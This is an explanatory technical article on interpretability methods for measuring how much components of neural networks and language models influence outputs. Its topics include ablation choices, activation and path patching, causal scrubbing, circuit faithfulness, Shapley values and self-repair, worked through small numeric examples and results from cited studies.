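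A system can use a component that it doesn't need. Suppose a lender's program stores each applicant's credit score in an early step, and a later step uses the stored score or looks it up again if none is stored. The best constant to replace the scores with is "nothing stored", which changes no decisions. Resampling gives applicants other people's scores and changes many decisions. An engineer who wants to delete the early step should rely on the optimal gap of zero, and an auditor who wants to know whether the stored scores determine who gets a loan should use resampling, because the stored scores do determine this when the program runs normally.

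Li and Janson acknowledge that an optimal constant may bring out mechanisms that the network doesn't normally use for the task. They doubt that a network would have many spare mechanisms on a complex task, because redundancy wastes capacity. That is a reasonable guess, but their experiments don't test it.

Resampling also requires no fitting, whereas the optimal constant depends on the task, the loss and which other components the analyst is ablating. Li and Janson had to use counterfactual ablation for two of the circuit searches they compared, because those searches consider many candidate circuits and refitting the constants for each one would have taken too long. Gradient descent may also miss the best constant, in which case the result is only an upper bound on the optimal gap.

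A donor value is one that the component actually produces, whereas a fitted constant may not be. Li and Janson reduce this problem for attention heads by allowing only constants in the directions that the head can write to. But a donor value can still be unrealistic in combination with the rest of the input, as it was with the surgeon's savings check.

Inserting information is a large part of the measure's original purpose. Someone who suspects a lender of using race wants to know whether applicants would get different decisions if the program treated them as someone else. How well the program would perform with no information is a separate question.

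### Patching from a chosen input

In activation patching, the analyst chooses the run that supplies the replacement value. The analyst usually works with two prompts, a clean one that the model answers correctly and a corrupted one with some detail changed, and inserts a value from the corrupted run to break the clean run or a value from the clean run to restore the corrupted one.

The two directions can give opposite results. Take an applicant with a high income who would pass the savings check, and another with a low income who fails it. The lender approves the first and rejects the second. An analyst swaps only the result of the income test:

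| Lender's rule | Breaking the approved run | Restoring the rejected run |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if either test passes | Still approved | Now approved |
| Approve only if both tests pass | Now rejected | Still rejected |

Under the first rule, a high income is enough for approval, but this applicant doesn't need one because their savings would also be enough. Under the second, a high income is necessary but not enough. Breaking a run by replacing a value tests whether the value is necessary in that run, while putting the original value back into a broken run tests whether it is enough to recover the answer.

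Resampling mixes the two directions because any two applicants are equally likely to appear in either order. For example, the income test's influence of 0.24 combines 0.18 from restored approvals and 0.06 from broken ones. Reporting both numbers is more informative than reporting only their total.

The result of restoring the original values also depends on how the analyst corrupted the run. Li and Janson gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding random noise to the tokens that name the subject lowered this to 12.3%, while replacing those tokens' vectors with an optimal constant lowered it to 8.7%.

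Li and Janson then restored the outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token and calculated how much of the lost probability came back. The best group of layers recovered 20.2% after noise and 42.6% after the constant. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7.0% after noise and 1.7% after the constant. Li and Janson conclude that the constant locates the important layers more precisely. It does give a sharper contrast, but nobody knows independently which layers should have scored zero.

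Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, restored runs on multiple-choice questions. They made corrupted prompts by moving either the letters of the options or their contents. Their score uses the logit ℓ of the answer to the clean prompt:

(ℓ_patched − ℓ_corrupted) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_corrupted).

A score of 0 means that patching restored nothing, and 1 means that the logit returned to its clean value. The score can also be negative, or exceed 1 if patching raises the logit above its clean value. Wong and colleagues saw scores above 1 when they patched a few directions at the last token before the answer.

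They also compared replacing the whole activation at the end of an option to changing it along only one direction, which they had found with a probe. In one test on Llama-3.2-3B, they moved the contents of the options and copied values between options with the same letter. Replacing the whole activation scored 0.178, compared with 0.747 for changing the single direction. Wong and colleagues suggest that the whole activation brought in information about the old contents that conflicted with the new prompt, which would be an example of spoofing. On Qwen3-8B the whole activation did better, at 0.910 against 0.380, so the explanation doesn't hold for every model.

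### Choosing a score

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of replacement. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, John and Mary, and always gives the one with the higher logit. The correct answer is John. An analyst ablates the same component on two prompts:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| John's logit minus Mary's | 6 → 3 | 0.1 → −0.1 |
| Probability of John | 99.8% → 95.3% | 52.5% → 47.5% |
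| Fall in logit difference | 3 | 0.2 |
| KL divergence | 0.039 | 0.005 |
| Rise in loss on the correct answer | 0.046 | 0.100 |
| Answer changes | No | Yes |

The component matters more on prompt A when measured by logit difference and KL divergence, but more on prompt B when measured by loss and changed answers. If every prompt in a dataset were like A, the ablation would halve the average logit difference without changing any answers. If all the component's donors had this effect, its resampled influence would be zero.

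Counting changed answers is easy to interpret, but it misses any contribution too small to change an answer by itself. The logit difference detects such contributions, but the analyst has to choose which two answers to compare. Comparing two logits is still safer than tracking one, because adding the same amount to every logit changes each logit but not the difference between them or the probabilities.

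KL divergence takes every possible answer into account, and García-Carrasco and colleagues prefer it because it works for any task with a one-token answer. It also can't be negative, so changes on different prompts don't cancel out when averaged, as changes in logit difference can.

Loss on the correct answer compares the ablated model with the truth instead of with the original model. Li and Janson describe a model that computes a good answer and then adds noise that leaves its average loss unchanged. Removing the noise would still change the predictions, so the KL divergence would be positive. Loss can even fall after an ablation if the component was making the predictions worse. Estimating a change in loss also takes more data than comparing two full sets of probabilities, because each piece of training text supplies only one correct next token.

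Van Breda and Acar's results also show that logits and answers can differ. They selected one circuit for the logarithm because its normalized logit score was 0.23, within their tolerance of 0.1 from the full model's 0.31. But the full model made the logarithm its first choice on 31% of the test equations, and the circuit never did. The logarithm was still among the circuit's top two choices 96% of the time, so a program that considers several candidates might still find the right formula. Van Breda and Acar recommend scoring by accuracy when explaining a model's behaviour to its users. For the same reason, counting changed decisions is the better measure for auditing, with KL divergence used to check for smaller effects.

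### Can a model predict the effect of patching?

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict the results of patching. For example, they might insert an activation from "Rome is the capital of" (the donor) at one token of "Paris is the capital of", then ask the model whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. Datta and colleagues also count whether the answer changes, but here the model predicts this for a single chosen donor.

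Patching one layer at a time changed too few answers to train on. The researchers therefore divided the model's layers into four blocks, averaged the donor's activations over a block and inserted the average into every layer of it. The predictions are about this coarse intervention, and the averaged vector may not match what any single layer produced.

They patched Llama-3.1-8B. A copy of it trained to explain the original generally predicted the results better than other models with the same training, including more capable ones. The same pattern held when the models were asked which parts of the prompt affect an answer and what Llama's internal features represent. They take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own computations.

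Some of the advantage probably comes from compatible internal representations. When models were asked to describe activations, their score was the correlation between the activity that a description predicted and the real activity. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.21, but Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.49. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B improved from 0.13 to 0.34 when Li and colleagues first trained a mapping from the smaller model's activations to its own.

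The training answers came from real patching experiments, so the explainer also learns any distortions in them. If inserting an activation changes the answer only because it conflicts with the rest of the prompt, an accurate explainer will predict the change, but its prediction won't show that the conflict caused it.

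## How is influence measured between two inner components?

The same procedure can measure a component's influence on any later component, not just the final output. To measure how much component A influences component B, the analyst replaces A's value with a donor's, recomputes the components between them, and records how often B's value changes. In the lender's program, replacing the income test's result changes the lender's decision only 24% of the time, but 48% of the time it changes whether the savings check runs.

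These influences don't always combine as one might expect. A can influence B, and B can influence the output, while A has no influence on the output at all. Suppose A is a fair coin toss recorded as 0 or 1, B copies A, and the output is A xor B, which is 1 when the two differ. The output is always 0. (The impossibility theorem for proxy use relied on the same cancellation.) The middle columns show what happens when A is 0 and the donor's value is 1:

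| Intervention | A, as the output reads it | B | Output | How often a random donor changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Replace A everywhere and recompute B | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Replace A only where the output reads it | 1 | 0 | 1 | Half the time |
| Replace A only where B reads it | 0 | 1 | 1 | Half the time |

The last three rows show that A's total influence on the output is 0, while its direct and indirect influences are both 0.5. A's influence on B is also 0.5, the highest possible for a fair bit. An engineer can use the total influence to check whether the coin toss affects the result, but understanding how the program works requires the other figures too, because the total would also be zero if the output ignored both A and B.

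### Mediation analysis

The distinction between direct and indirect effects comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to find out how a treatment has its effect. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure and reduces the risk of a stroke. Blood pressure is a possible mediator. The direct effect is the change in stroke risk if a patient takes the drug but their blood pressure stays where it would have been without the drug. The indirect effect is the change in risk if the patient doesn't take the drug but their blood pressure falls to where the drug would have brought it.

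Statisticians must rely on assumptions to estimate these effects, because no doctor can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. But an analyst with access to a network can run it on both inputs and combine the values. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) proposes mediation analysis as a common foundation for research on networks, where most studies evaluate their findings in ad hoc ways.

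Direct and total effects can differ a lot in language models. Researchers can estimate an attention head's direct effect by converting the vector it writes to the residual stream straight into logits, which leaves out anything later layers do with it. Ablating the head and rerunning the later layers gives the total effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that the two measures are much less correlated than one would expect. In its experiments, when one attention layer was ablated, a later layer appeared to take over its function.

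### Path patching

Path patching measures the influence that passes along one chosen route. To test the route from A through B to the output, the analyst follows four steps:

1. Run the network on the original input and store every component's value.
2. Run it on the donor input and store A's value.
3. Run it on the original input with A's donor value, but freeze every component between A and B at its value from step 1. Recompute B and store the result.
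4. Run it on the original input again, with A back at its original value and B at its value from step 3. Recompute everything after B and compare the output with the one from step 1.

An analyst who only wants to know A's direct influence on B can stop after step 3.

Suppose a third component, M, also reads A and feeds into B:

- M = A + 1
- B = A × M
- output = A + B

On the original input A is 2, and on the donor input it is 5.

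| Where the analyst uses A's donor value | M | B | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3 | 6 | 8 | – |
| Only in the output | 3 | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| Only in B | 3 | 15 | 17 | 9 |
| Only in M | 6 | 12 | 14 | 6 |
| Everywhere | 6 | 30 | 35 | 27 |

The changes through the three routes add up to 18, but replacing A everywhere changes the output by 27. The other 9 comes from B, which multiplies A by M, so changing both together has a greater effect than the sum of changing each separately. Adding up the routes understates A's total influence here, but overstated it with the coin toss.

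In a transformer, the analyst swaps A's vector in step 3 only in the copy of the residual stream that B reads. If A and B are attention heads, the analyst must also decide whether to freeze the MLP blocks between them. If those blocks are allowed to recompute, the route includes any influence that passes through them.

There are many routes to test. GPT-2 small has only 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, but more than 11,000 pairs in which one can feed into the other. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects instead of running every replacement. As Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, explain, attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's value by the gradient of the output score L, which is how fast L changes as that value changes:

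estimated effect = (a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂L/∂a.

a(x) is the component's value on the original input, and a(x′) is its value on the donor input. The estimate can be badly wrong if the gradient is near zero at the original value. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

### Interchange interventions

An analyst can know that A influences B without knowing what A's value represents. Distributed alignment search tests hypotheses about what a value represents with interchange interventions, which use the same donor input to replace a component's value and the matching variable in a proposed algorithm. The output must then change in the way the algorithm predicts, whereas any change in the output counts toward resampled influence.

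In the coin-toss program, for example, one analyst might propose that B copies A, and another that B is always 0 and the program returns B. Both accounts correctly predict that the output is always 0 when the program runs normally. Replacing B's value with a donor's changes the output half the time, which only the first account predicts.

This test is part of the theory of causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present the theory in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for finding algorithms that faithfully simplify a network. Stanford AI Lab describes an early use of the test in 2020, on transformers that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

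Recent scores are well below 100% for some variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition between methods for finding variables and circuits in language models. One test used facts about cities, such as the country each one is in. On Llama-3.1 8B, replacing the country features found by distributed alignment search had the predicted effect 58% of the time, averaged across layers. Two variants that added non-linear functions during training both reached 70%. For the carried digit in two-digit addition, no method exceeded 65% in any layer. Arad and colleagues caution that the non-linear results need further checks because of the problem with flexible mappings that Sutter and colleagues identified.

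### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually tests one variable at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test a whole explanation at once by resampling. If an explanation is right, many values inside the network can be swapped between inputs without affecting the network's behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as possible and measures how much of the network's performance remains. A longer write-up by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, points out that ordinary ablation is suited to testing which components matter but not what information each one processes.

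A hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the network's computations, a simpler graph that interprets them, and a correspondence between the two. Components with no counterpart in the simpler graph are supposed to be unimportant.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and predicts a true or false label. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D is true if either check passes. Another component that feeds into D, called C, is supposed to be unimportant, as is the third number. One run of the test might go as follows:

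1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 2, 7). D should be true because the first number is above 3.
2. Draw another input on which D should be true, say (1, 9, 4). This time the second number is responsible.
3. For A, draw an input that gives the same result as (1, 9, 4) on the first check, say (2, 8, 6). For B, draw one that gives the same result on the second check, say (7, 5, 1).
4. Take C's value from any random input. Do the same for the numbers that A and B are supposed to ignore.
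5. Compute D from these values and compare the network's prediction with the correct label for (5, 2, 7).

If the hypothesis is right, the prediction should be as good as before, even though none of the values has to come from the reference input. In a larger network, the procedure works recursively back from the output, drawing a new input for each important component. Each new input must match the previous one in what the hypothesis says that component represents.

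The score compares the network's average loss during these runs with its normal loss:

score = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_normal).

L_shuffled is the loss when the researchers randomly reassign the correct labels. A score of 100% means the swaps did not increase the loss, and 0% means the predictions were no better than predictions made for an unrelated input.

### Brackets and repeated text

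Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The researchers made three claims about it:

- Three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind. The third checks that no bracket closes before it opens.
- The first two heads rely on an earlier head that computes the proportion of opening brackets, and on the first bracket itself.
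- The third head relies on a check of the nesting depth at every position.

The first two claims together scored 88%, and the first and third scored 84%. All three together scored 72%, in a test that combined values from up to 51 inputs in a single run. The researchers concluded that their explanation was reasonable but incomplete.

The 72% makes the explanation look better than it is. It corresponds to a loss of 1.22. A program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of balance, the true proportion in the data, would have a loss of about 0.57 and score about 87% on the same scale. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the explanation, because scrubbing leaves the network as confident as before and the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. But it shows that a score of 72% doesn't mean the explanation is 72% complete.

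The second test concerned induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue repeated text. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier, an induction head can help the model predict "Potter" the next time it sees "Harry". The head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies a value from the tokens that match. In the simplest explanation, the query and value depend only on the token at their own position, and the key depends on the token before it. This explanation scored only 35% in a two-layer model without MLP blocks.

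The researchers then allowed the head to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and let the query and value use more of the first layer's output. They also separately treated three first-layer heads that look for earlier copies of the current token. These changes raised the score to 86%, but *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that the final hypotheses were still not fully specific or understandable to a human.

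Part of such an increase in score can come from the hypothesis allowing fewer swaps. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters everywhere would allow no swaps and score 100%. A high score is impressive only if the hypothesis allows many swaps.

### How a false hypothesis can pass

Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can fail to reject a hypothesis that is wrong in important ways. For example, a network may use a rule of thumb along with other components that suppress the rule when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, those components only worsen the network's output. A hypothesis that leaves them out can therefore score well by overstating how much the rule contributes.

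Swaps can also remove the correlation between errors. Suppose two components each add noise with a variance of 1 to the output, and the two noise terms have a correlation of 0.5. In the real network, their combined noise has a variance of 3. Drawing the components' values from separate inputs removes the correlation and reduces the variance to 2, so a hypothesis that ignores the correlation may appear more accurate than one that includes it.

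The coin-toss program shows a related problem. By default, all unimportant components that feed into the same later component take their values from the same random input. If the hypothesis is that neither A nor B matters, their values come from the same donor and still match. The output stays at 0, so the hypothesis passes even though it leaves out the cancellation between A and B. Using separate donors for A and B would change the output half the time.

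The method also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the dataset, and it can't test a swap if no other input has the required property. Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever that changes the score most, which would reveal some of what the hypothesis omits.

In a comment on the post a few months later, one of the researchers wrote that they no longer knew what the scores meant, and suggested judging explanations by their usefulness for another task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the project, later said its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon the field. Another commenter found that published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic held up well under the test.

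### Do circuits hold up?

Much of the research on connections between components aims to find the circuit behind a particular task. Published circuits sometimes contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) found that removing 20% of the connections from two known circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

In the BlackboxNLP competition, teams submitted circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of a network. The organizers replaced everything outside each circuit with values from an edited prompt and computed

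faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(network) − m(empty)),

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the edited prompt, and "empty" means that every component has its edited value. One score measures how far faithfulness is from 1 across the nine sizes, so lower is better.

On indirect object identification, random circuits scored between 0.69 and 0.75, while the best method for each of the four models scored between 0.01 and 0.03. Circuits for harder tasks were less faithful, and the best score on difficult science questions with Llama-3.1 8B was 0.18. Methods that worked on one model didn't always work on another. For the same task, scoring whole paths from input to output gave 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on Qwen-2.5 0.5B.

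A second score is higher the more strongly a circuit favors the right answer. The best circuits for GPT-2 small scored 2.43, which is possible only if some of them favored the right answer more strongly than the full network did. Such circuits are useful for finding components that help with a task, but they leave out whatever normally counteracts those components. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method was clearly best, because the top method depended on the score.

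A circuit can also reproduce a model's answers without being specific to the task. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used attribution methods to select the top 10% of components. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of that task's examples. They repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons instead of whole heads and blocks.

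The reuse figures below are the median share of an example's circuit that was also in the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when the researchers zeroed its own circuit minus the drop when they zeroed another task's circuit, in percentage points.

| Circuit made of | Attribution method | Reuse across examples | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
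|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. Circuits of neurons were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

The lack of specificity is less surprising given how many MLP blocks the larger circuits contained. With EAP-IG, the typical circuit for an addition problem included all 28 MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B and about 24 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Removing that many would hurt performance on almost any task. Li and Subramani wanted a control group with the same mix of components, to separate a circuit's importance from the general damage of removing so many parts, but too few MLP blocks remained outside these circuits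 to form one.

The choice of attribution method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. The circuit reported for a task therefore depends partly on the method used to find it.

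Switching from zero to mean ablation changed little. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, accuracy losses under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97. Li and Subramani mention resample ablation as another option but didn't test it, so their results don't show whether the circuits would look more specific if the replacement values came from individual donors.

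## When is the measured influence too low or too high?

Like the three copies of the savings check, a component with duplicates can have an influence of zero because the other copies outvote any single replacement. Replacing several copies can change the output, but how often depends on where the new values come from. Suppose every input contains a fair bit, and a program copies that bit to three places and outputs the value that most of the copies hold. An analyst who replaces some of the copies gets these chances of a changed output:

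| Copies replaced | All values from one donor | Each value from a separate donor |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Three | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If both replacement values come from one donor, they agree with each other, so the output changes whenever the donor's bit differs from the original, which is half the time. If they come from two separate donors, both donors' bits must differ from the original, which happens a quarter of the time. With three separate donors, at least two of the bits must differ, which happens half the time, in four of the eight equally likely combinations.

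An auditor who tests copies of a component one at a time would report that none of them matters. This can also happen without exact copies. Datta and colleagues describe a classifier that outputs yes only for people who are both old and well paid. For someone young and badly paid, changing either field alone leaves the output at no, but changing both can switch it to yes. They also measured each field's influence on a classifier's predictions for 19,537 people in census data, and for more than half of them, no single field had any influence.

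### Sharing out the influence of a group

Replacing components together removes the false zero. Datta and colleagues define the set influence of a group of fields, S, as

ι(S) = Q(X) − Q(X with every field in S copied from U),

where U is a single donor, as in the middle column of the table. Using one donor preserves the correlations among the replaced fields, so a donor's income arrives together with the same donor's age. The marginal influence of a field i is the amount it adds to a group:

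ι(i, S) = ι(S ∪ {i}) − ι(S).

The first of the three copies that the analyst replaces adds nothing, the second adds 1/2, and the third adds nothing. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how partners should divide joint earnings, removes this dependence on order by averaging what each copy adds over every possible order. Each copy comes second in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. With separate donors, the three additions are 0, 1/4 and 1/4, which also average 1/6.

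Datta and colleagues favour the Shapley value because it is the only measure with three properties:

- Components that have the same effect on every group get equal shares.
- The shares add up to the influence of replacing everything, which here is 1/2.
- If a component adds at least as much to every group in one system as it does in another, its share in the first system is at least as large.

The Banzhaf index, which gives equal weight to every group instead of every order, lacks the second property. With one donor it gives each copy 1/4, and the total of 3/4 is more than the effect that replacing all three can have.

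You can't tell from a Shapley value whether a component has a duplicate. Suppose a different program holds three independent fair bits and uses a different one to decide each third of its cases. Replacing one bit changes the output 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of the time, and its Shapley value is also 1/6. Deleting one of these bits would damage a third of the cases, whereas deleting one of the three copies in the first program would have no effect. It therefore makes sense to report the Shapley value alongside the influence of replacing each component alone.

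The other drawback is the amount of computation. A system with n components has 2ⁿ groups, so analysts estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. Adding a component can change the result by anything from −1 to 1. That range is twice as wide as 0 to 1, so Hoeffding's inequality requires four times as many orders, about 18,400 instead of 4,612 for an error of 0.02 at 95% confidence. Each order requires one network run per component, so the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small would need almost 3 million runs.

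### Backup behaviour in language models

In the majority vote, replacing one copy doesn't change what the others do. In language models, however, later components can respond to an ablation, as *The Hydra Effect* reported in 2023. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training and so rewards it for having backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect outside narrow tasks. They ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using text from across the training data. Later components made up for part of the lost effect. The amount varied greatly between prompts, and on some prompts these components added back more than the ablation had removed.

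Some of this repair happens without a spare component. Before a network converts the residual stream into logits, it rescales the stream to a standard size. Suppose two heads each contribute 3 in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the stream has length 8 at right angles to that direction. The stream's total length is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so rescaling it to length 1 leaves 6/10 = 0.6 in the direction of the right answer. If one head is removed, the length falls to √(3² + 8²) = 8.5, which leaves 3/8.5 = 0.35. At the old scale, it would have been 0.3. Rescaling has therefore restored about a sixth of the loss, with no change in the other head's output. Rushing and Nanda name this rescaling as one of two repair mechanisms. The other, which they call anti-erasure, involves a small number of neurons that counteract what a head has written. If they do this less once the head is removed,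 part of its effect returns.

More recent work suggests that erasure is routine in many models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's vector tended to partly oppose the previous layer's. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' vectors was about −0.2, where 0 means perpendicular and −1 means exactly opposed. Vectors from layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The pattern develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

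An ablation can measure less than a layer's direct effect when the next layer partly cancels what that layer writes. If one layer writes a vector c and the next writes −0.3c along with some new content, removing c also removes the correction. The residual stream then changes by only 0.7c, even though no other part has taken over the first layer's job. When Patrawala and colleagues intervened on the earlier layer, they found that the next layer's correction grew with the strength of the earlier layer's output. But GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup heads that researchers found in that model.

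Reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, show a similar gap between direct and total effects. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) ranked the components of two reward models by their direct contribution to the score and by how much patching them changed it. The mean correlation between the rankings was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. Nadaf plausibly suggests that redundant pathways compensate for a patched component, but a low correlation could also occur because the patched values conflict with the rest of the run.

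### Interaction effects

Backup behaviour is one example of an interaction, meaning that the effect of replacing a component depends on the state of the others. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure a component's interaction with the rest of a network by patching in both directions:

interaction = (loss from breaking the clean run) − (gain from restoring the corrupted run).

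The lender's two approval rules give the extreme values of the interaction. If passing either test is enough, removing the income test's result doesn't change the decision but restoring it does, so the interaction is 0 − 1 = −1. If applicants must pass both tests, removing the result changes the decision but restoring it doesn't, so the interaction is 1 − 0 = 1.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied this to the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification. Earlier researchers had found "name mover" heads, which write the right name to the output, and backup heads, which became important only after the researchers ablated the name movers. Restoring one name mover in corrupted runs raised the difference between the right and wrong names' logits by 2.575. Breaking it in clean runs lowered the difference by only 0.294, so its interaction was −2.281.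 Among the model's 144 heads, it ranked first by the effect of restoring it and twelfth by the effect of breaking it.

Four of the backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th when restored but between 15th and 128th when broken. Three of the four mattered about as much as before when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all the name movers together, so the difference in rank wasn't evidence that they duplicate the name movers. Another backup head, which had hardly any interaction of its own, did compensate, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31. A negative interaction therefore shows that a head matters less when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, but it doesn't identify a duplicate. Only group ablations can do that, and 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

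Ablating a larger group of heads can also have a smaller effect. Ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. These 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact and push it towards the wrong name when it isn't, so no single number can describe their influence.

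Ranking heads only by the effect of restoring them misses other heads. Nine heads in the circuit help detect a repeated name. All nine were in the top 26 when heads were ranked by the effect of breaking them, but only one was when they were ranked by the effect of restoring them. The corrupted prompts contained three different names, so there was no repetition for a restored head's information to work with.

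Interactions are smaller when the two prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that an interaction can't exceed the product of three quantities: how far the patch moves the component, how far the change of prompt moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the output curves between those states. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural. On indirect object identification, the correlation was 0.919 when the two names were swapped and 0.509 when they were replaced with three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, unrelated names gave a correlation of 0.15.

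Resampled influence draws its donors at random, so it is usually at the far end of this scale. It mixes breaking and restoring, so it doesn't miss a component whose influence appears in only one of the two, but it can still miss a component that has exact copies.

### Learning from random groups

Researchers can look for influential groups without choosing them in advance. COAR, a method from Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, works as follows:

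1. Ablate a random fraction of the components, run the model on one example and record the output.
2. Repeat this many times with different random groups.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output by adding up a weight for each component left intact.

A component's weight in the regression estimates its average contribution across many different states of the other components. Shah and colleagues treated each of the 2,306 filters of a small image classifier as a component. They ablated 10% of the filters at a time, setting their parameters to zero, and repeated this 50,000 times. They tested the weights on random groups of components that they had not used to fit the regression. In all three of their image classifiers, the predictions correlated more closely with the real results than those of four other methods did. One of those methods adds up the effects of ablating components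 one at a time.

In the majority vote, suppose an analyst replaces each copy with probability α, taking all replacement values from one shared donor, and fits the regression to the changes in output. Each copy then gets a weight of α(1 − α), which is 0.09 for α = 0.1. The regression therefore detects influence that replacing copies one at a time measures as zero, but the size of the weight depends on α. The weight's average over α from 0 to 1 is 1/6, the Shapley value.

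But the regression still misrepresents the vote. With α = 0.1, it predicts a change about 8% of the time when the analyst replaces one copy (the true figure is 0%) and 26% of the time when they replace all three (the true figure is 50%). A sum of separate weights can't represent a rule in which replacing one copy has no effect and replacing two has the full effect. Adding a term for each pair would help, but the small classifier's filters alone form about 2.7 million pairs.

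Ablating 10% of a network at once also changes its state a great deal. Shah and colleagues warn that ablating components shifts activations away from their usual values, so it doesn't simply remove the components. Their weights predict the effects of that shift and don't necessarily describe how the model works without intervention.

### Replacements that conflict with the rest of the run

The measured influence can also be too high when a replacement creates a combination of values that never occurs in normal runs. Suppose a program stores each applicant's region in two places, uses neither copy to make its decision, and stops with an error if the copies disagree, which they never do normally. If the applicants are split evenly between two regions, replacing one copy with a donor's causes an error half the time. The measured influence is then 0.5, although the region has never affected anyone's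 result. Replacing both copies with the same donor's lowers it to zero.

Joint replacement can therefore correct measurements that are too low or too high, as long as the analyst knows which components to replace together. In a program, the code may show this, but in a neural network, anything that was never active in ordinary runs could act as the error check.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, construct a small example. A layer's activation has four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units:

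- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds up the units and outputs class A if the total is above zero and class B otherwise. The first four rows below are the only activations that occur normally.

| Activation | Values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
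| Class A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, shifted towards A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
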